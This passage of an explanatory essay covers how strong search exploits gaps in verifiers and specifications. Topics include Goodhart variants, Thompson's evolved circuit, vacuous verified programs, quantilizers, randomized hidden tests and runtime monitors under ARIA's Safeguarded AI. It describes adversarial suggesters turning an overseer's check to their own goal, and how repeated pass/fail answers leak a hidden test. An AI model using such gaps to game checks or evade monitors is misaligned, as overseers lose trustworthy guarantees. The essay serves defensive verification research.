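Selection can do harm when the guarantee allows rare exceptions, or when an assumption is false for some plans. Suppose that one plan in a million makes diamond, and that the coarse model passes all of these. Of the other plans, one in 10,000 makes soot but passes because of a gap in the model. The model classifies 99.99% of plans correctly, yet about 99% of the plans that pass make soot. This can happen without anyone intending it, because good plans are rarer than the model's mistakes. The share of passing plans that fail to meet the goal grows as the goal gets harder.

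### When a small failure probability survives a search

Suppose that each plan fails with probability at most δ, where the probability is over the starting microstate. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so for a list of m plans

P(at least one plan on the list would fail) ≤ mδ.

This is the *union bound*. With δ = 10^-6 and m = 10^9, the right side is 1,000, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. If every plan had a failure chance of exactly 10^-6, about a thousand plans on the list would fail from the actual starting microstate.

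The suggester won't necessarily pick one of the thousand. If it has no information about the microstate beyond what the verifier's probability takes into account, its choice is independent of which plans would fail, so the chosen plan fails with probability at most 10^-6, however long the list is. But if the suggester has extra sensor readings, its choice may depend on the microstate, and the verifier can then rely only on the union bound.

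Random errors in the check itself are more dangerous, because a search directly selects the bad plans they let through. If a test passes a bad plan one time in a million, and a suggester submits a billion bad plans, about a thousand of them pass. When the errors are independent each time, an easy remedy is to require three passes, which cuts each bad plan's chance of passing to 10^-18 and the chance that any of the billion passes to one in a billion. Repeating the test does not help against a miscalibrated thermometer, which gives the same wrong reading every time.

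The failure probabilities in statistical mechanics are much smaller. For a gas of N = 10^22 molecules, a failure probability of 2^-N stays negligible even when multiplied by a billion. The union bound can even cover every plan anyone could write down. Fewer than 2^(B+1) plans can be described in at most B bits, so the chance that any of them fails is below 2^(B+1−N). A one-terabyte plan has 8 × 10^12 bits, which is negligible next to 10^22. A plan would need roughly as many bits as the gas has molecules to pick out the exceptions.

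This argument requires δ to be about 2^-N for every plan on the list, with the probability taken over the microstate before the plan begins. Otherwise even a very short plan can reach the exceptions. The two radio pulses of Hahn's spin echo do this if the verifier assumes fresh randomness between them. The 2^-N guarantee therefore holds after a search only if the plan cannot influence the randomness that the verifier relies on.

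### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a measure can fail to deliver what the measure stood for.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure M equals the true value V plus random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for a high error. If V and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of a billion plans scores about 8.6, and on average half of that is error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure avoids this effect. But it is harmless for a yes-or-no goal when someone has proved that the error never exceeds ε and the plan meets the goal shrunk by ε. The selected plan's error may then be as large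 as ε, but the plan still meets the original goal. A margin based on the average error doesn't guarantee this.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system out of the region where people observed the relationship. The fitted law may be too simple, like a straight line through a curve, or the underlying process may change. Suppose engineers measure diamond growth between 700 and 900 °C and find that the growth rate rises steadily with temperature. A suggester that extrapolated the line would propose 1,600 °C, where diamond turns into graphite. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimization gets stronger.

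In *causal* Goodhart, the action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a model of wind speeds may be accurate until someone uses it to place so many windmills that they slow the wind. In a diamond reactor, a probe that examines only the surface is informative as long as the surface and the interior grow in the same way. A plan that coats graphite with a thin layer of diamond passes this check, but the interior is still graphite.

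*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal, such as a suggester that wants something other than diamond. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the overseer's measure is its goal plus an error X, and the other agent selects for its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, the agent's selection doesn't favour its goal over the full set of states, because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But the overseer then keeps only the states that score well on its measure. X is usually positive in those states, so the overseer's check helps the agent select for its own goal.

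### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit found by a search that was not required to respect the digital abstraction. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose logic cells have configurable functions and connections. The configuration of this corner took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz square wave and another for a 10 kHz square wave. It had no clock or outside components to time the input, and each cell responded in less than five billionths of a second, which is less than 1/20,000 of a cycle of either wave.

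The search was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies, mixes and mutates the best candidates:

1. It started with 50 random configurations.
2. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average outputs.
3. It kept the best configuration unchanged and bred 49 new ones, favouring high scorers as parents.
4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

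The score had to be corrected for small effects in the measuring equipment. Otherwise, circuits that just copied the input to the output would have scored slightly above zero, and the search would have got stuck on them. In the first generation, the highest-scoring circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and its score was due to noise.

The final circuit did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, he held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed their values. One was essential although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

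In the digital model of the chip, an unconnected cell can't affect the output. A valid proof in that model could therefore conclude that the corner cell can be safely switched off, which would be false for the real chip. The genetic algorithm did not have to follow chip makers' design rules, so it could keep any physical effect that raised the score.

Because the algorithm scored circuits on a real chip, the circuit it produced worked under the test conditions. It handled the roughly 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he loaded the final population into another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, though 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches,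 at different temperatures and supply voltages, and acknowledged that no set of tests could cover every combination. A search scored by a simulation could also exploit effects that exist only in the simulation.

### Meeting a specification without meeting its intent

Proof checkers rarely make mistakes, so a weak specification is usually a much bigger problem than an error in the checker. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must satisfy, so the verifier had no such statement to prove. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification.

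The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was not cheating by leaving one out. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without mentioning the separate specification. Their result is a reason not to report "99% verified" as if it meant "99% correct".

Their own system requires the reference, and some of its programs still failed. On two sets of tasks in the language Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed tests that the system had not been given. Possible causes include weak specifications, faults in the translation to Rust, and faults in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a weak specification with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

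A good way to find such weaknesses is to test the specification itself. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, does this with a method called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and checks that the program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Experts also reviewed every specification in the benchmark. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's checks to 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed their tests, and only 535 (41%) passed every check.

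Other studies point to the same weakness. *Re:Form* (2025), which trains models to write Dafny specifications, analyses 115 failures and classes 60 as weak specifications but only 4 as trivial ones. Many of the weak ones passed verification on their own and failed only when compared with a reference. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a model that reads a faulty program can write a specification that describes the fault as correct behaviour. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), the benchmark *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that running specifications on examples catches errors that language models miss when they are asked to judge the specifications.

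Mathematics shows the effect of selection most clearly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, collects more than 7,500 mathematical statements in the proof language Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove them, and people who inspect the results mainly find statements that were formalized wrongly. Yet such statements seem to be a minority of the collection. An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their sources, only 3 of which weakened the claim. Flawed versions of hard open problems are often easy, so provers succeed on the flawed versions first. The project has fixed 291 errors and uses the provers' results to find more.

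The same thing happens without formal statements. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a search for answers to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news summary, mathematicians graded 200 of the answers and found 63 correct under some reading of the problem. Only 13 were correct under the intended reading, so about four in five of the technically correct answers solved a problem other than the intended one.

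As proofs get cheaper, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the theorem statements. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the best model could prove only 14% of its programs correct on the first attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that by October, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The researchers translated the programs and specifications into Lean and let the agents fill in only the proofs, and the checker rejected any submission that changed even one byte of the statement.

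Locking the statement prevents a search from weakening it, but the statement could still be wrong. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the translated specifications on correct answers and on deliberately altered ones. An agent reviewed the rest, though only a sample in some groups. These checks found no wrong or weakened specifications.

The goal predicate G from the diamond example would fail a test of this kind. G sets a minimum fraction but no minimum number of atoms, so a plan that pumped the region empty and left one speck of diamond a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across would satisfy it. Testing G on a nearly empty region would reveal the mistake, and adding a minimum number of atoms would correct it. Testing G on graphite would not reveal the mistake, because G rejects graphite.

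### Limiting what a search can exploit

The most direct protection is to refuse any plan outside the conditions in which people have tested the bridging laws. This guards against extremal Goodhart, but it also excludes unfamiliar plans that might be better, and finding such plans is often the reason for using a powerful search. The tested conditions are also hard to define. If a reactor has ten settings and engineers try five levels of each separately, they need about 50 runs, but the levels can combine in nearly ten million ways. A search can therefore find a plan that keeps every setting within its tested range but uses a combination nobody has tried.

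Software that enforces these limits may also have faults. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" is incomplete, and proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. For example, a fuse caps the heater's power under every plan, but it protects only against dangers that need more power than the fuse allows.

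Another option is to search less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted source of ordinary plans and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. This raises the probability of any kind of bad plan by at most a factor of 1/q. If one in a million ordinary plans is disastrous, a random choice from the top thousandth is disastrous at most one time in a thousand. However, the agent never does better than a very good ordinary plan, and someone has to supply the trusted source and know how often its plans go wrong.

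Larger margins help if large errors are rare enough. If each plan's prediction error follows a bell curve, a margin of 4.8 standard deviations limits one plan's chance of failure to a millionth. To keep the chance that any of a billion plans fails below a millionth, the margin only has to grow to 7.9 standard deviations. But if the chance of an error larger than s falls off as 1/s², the margin is 1,000 units for one plan and about 32 million for a billion plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that with long tails, optimizing the measure can make the true goal worse. Data on ordinary plans contain few extreme errors, so they are a poor guide to the tail. Wide margins also reject plans that would have worked.

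A verifier can also randomize details after the suggester has committed to a plan. It might shift the temperature slightly, choose which piece of the crystal to examine, or assign the plan to one of several reactors. If a plan depends on a fault that occupies a thousandth of the range of random shifts, it hits the fault only one time in a thousand. Good plans must tolerate the shifts too, so the agent gives up some precision. Randomizing doesn't help with a fault that covers the whole range. The details must also stay secret, which gets harder with repeated use. Each "pass" or "fail" reveals up to one bit about a fixed hidden test, so thirty answers can be enough to single out one possibility in a billion. A verifier that answers many queries therefore needs fresh random choices each time.

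Independent measurements make it harder for one error to decide the result. If X-ray diffraction and light absorption each miss one bad crystal in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both miss only one in a million. But a search for crystals that pass both tests also selects for bad ones that both tests miss. The errors may also be related, for instance if neither test can detect a small pocket of graphite deep inside. It helps to keep one method out of the search and use it only on the final product. The most informative tests, such as cutting the crystal open, destroy part of it. Testing the product also happens after the action, so a bad crystal can still be rejected, but it's too late to prevent other harm, such as a fire.

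### Monitoring the assumptions while a plan runs

To stop a plan before it does damage, the agent has to check its assumptions during the run. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) includes these checks in its programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), describes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report anomalies that may affect safety. For physical systems, it suggests a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers the behaviour of all three together.

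Such a certificate has to show that the backup acts in time. Suppose a proof about the diamond reactor assumes at most 100 parts per million of oxygen, the normal level is 10, and the worst credible leak adds 5 per second. The assumption fails 18 seconds after the leak starts. If the sensor takes 3 seconds to respond and the reactor needs another 10 to reach a safe state, the backup works with 5 seconds to spare. The verifier has to repeat this calculation for every plan, because a search may favour plans that heat or fill the reactor faster and leave less time. Some actions, such as releasing a gas into the air, have no safe state to return to.

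Monitoring can also produce false alarms that stop runs that would otherwise have been completed. A sensor that takes one reading a second takes about 1.8 million readings in three weeks. If one reading in 10,000 is a false alarm, the reactor stops about 180 times. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false stops but delays real ones. Monitors also measure only the coarse variables that somebody chose, so a monitor of total magnetism would miss the hidden order in a spin echo.

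Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis therefore funds tools that help people examine these, such as tools for finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The recent results on verified programs support this view. In VeriContest, proofs were the main obstacle, but within five months they cost about a dollar each. Deciding whether a specification is right still takes tests and expert review.

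In the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what the AI does. In the new thesis, ARIA considers timely international agreement on this less likely and focuses instead on making society more resilient. It also moves £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and proof, because AI in general has advanced faster than ARIA expected.

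The first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled the £59 million programme's planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and gave £22 million to eight projects on secure software and hardware. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure of proofs about physical systems. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will be completed. According to the programme's thesis, ARIA plans to move into areas such as energy, transport and industrial processes as the tools mature.
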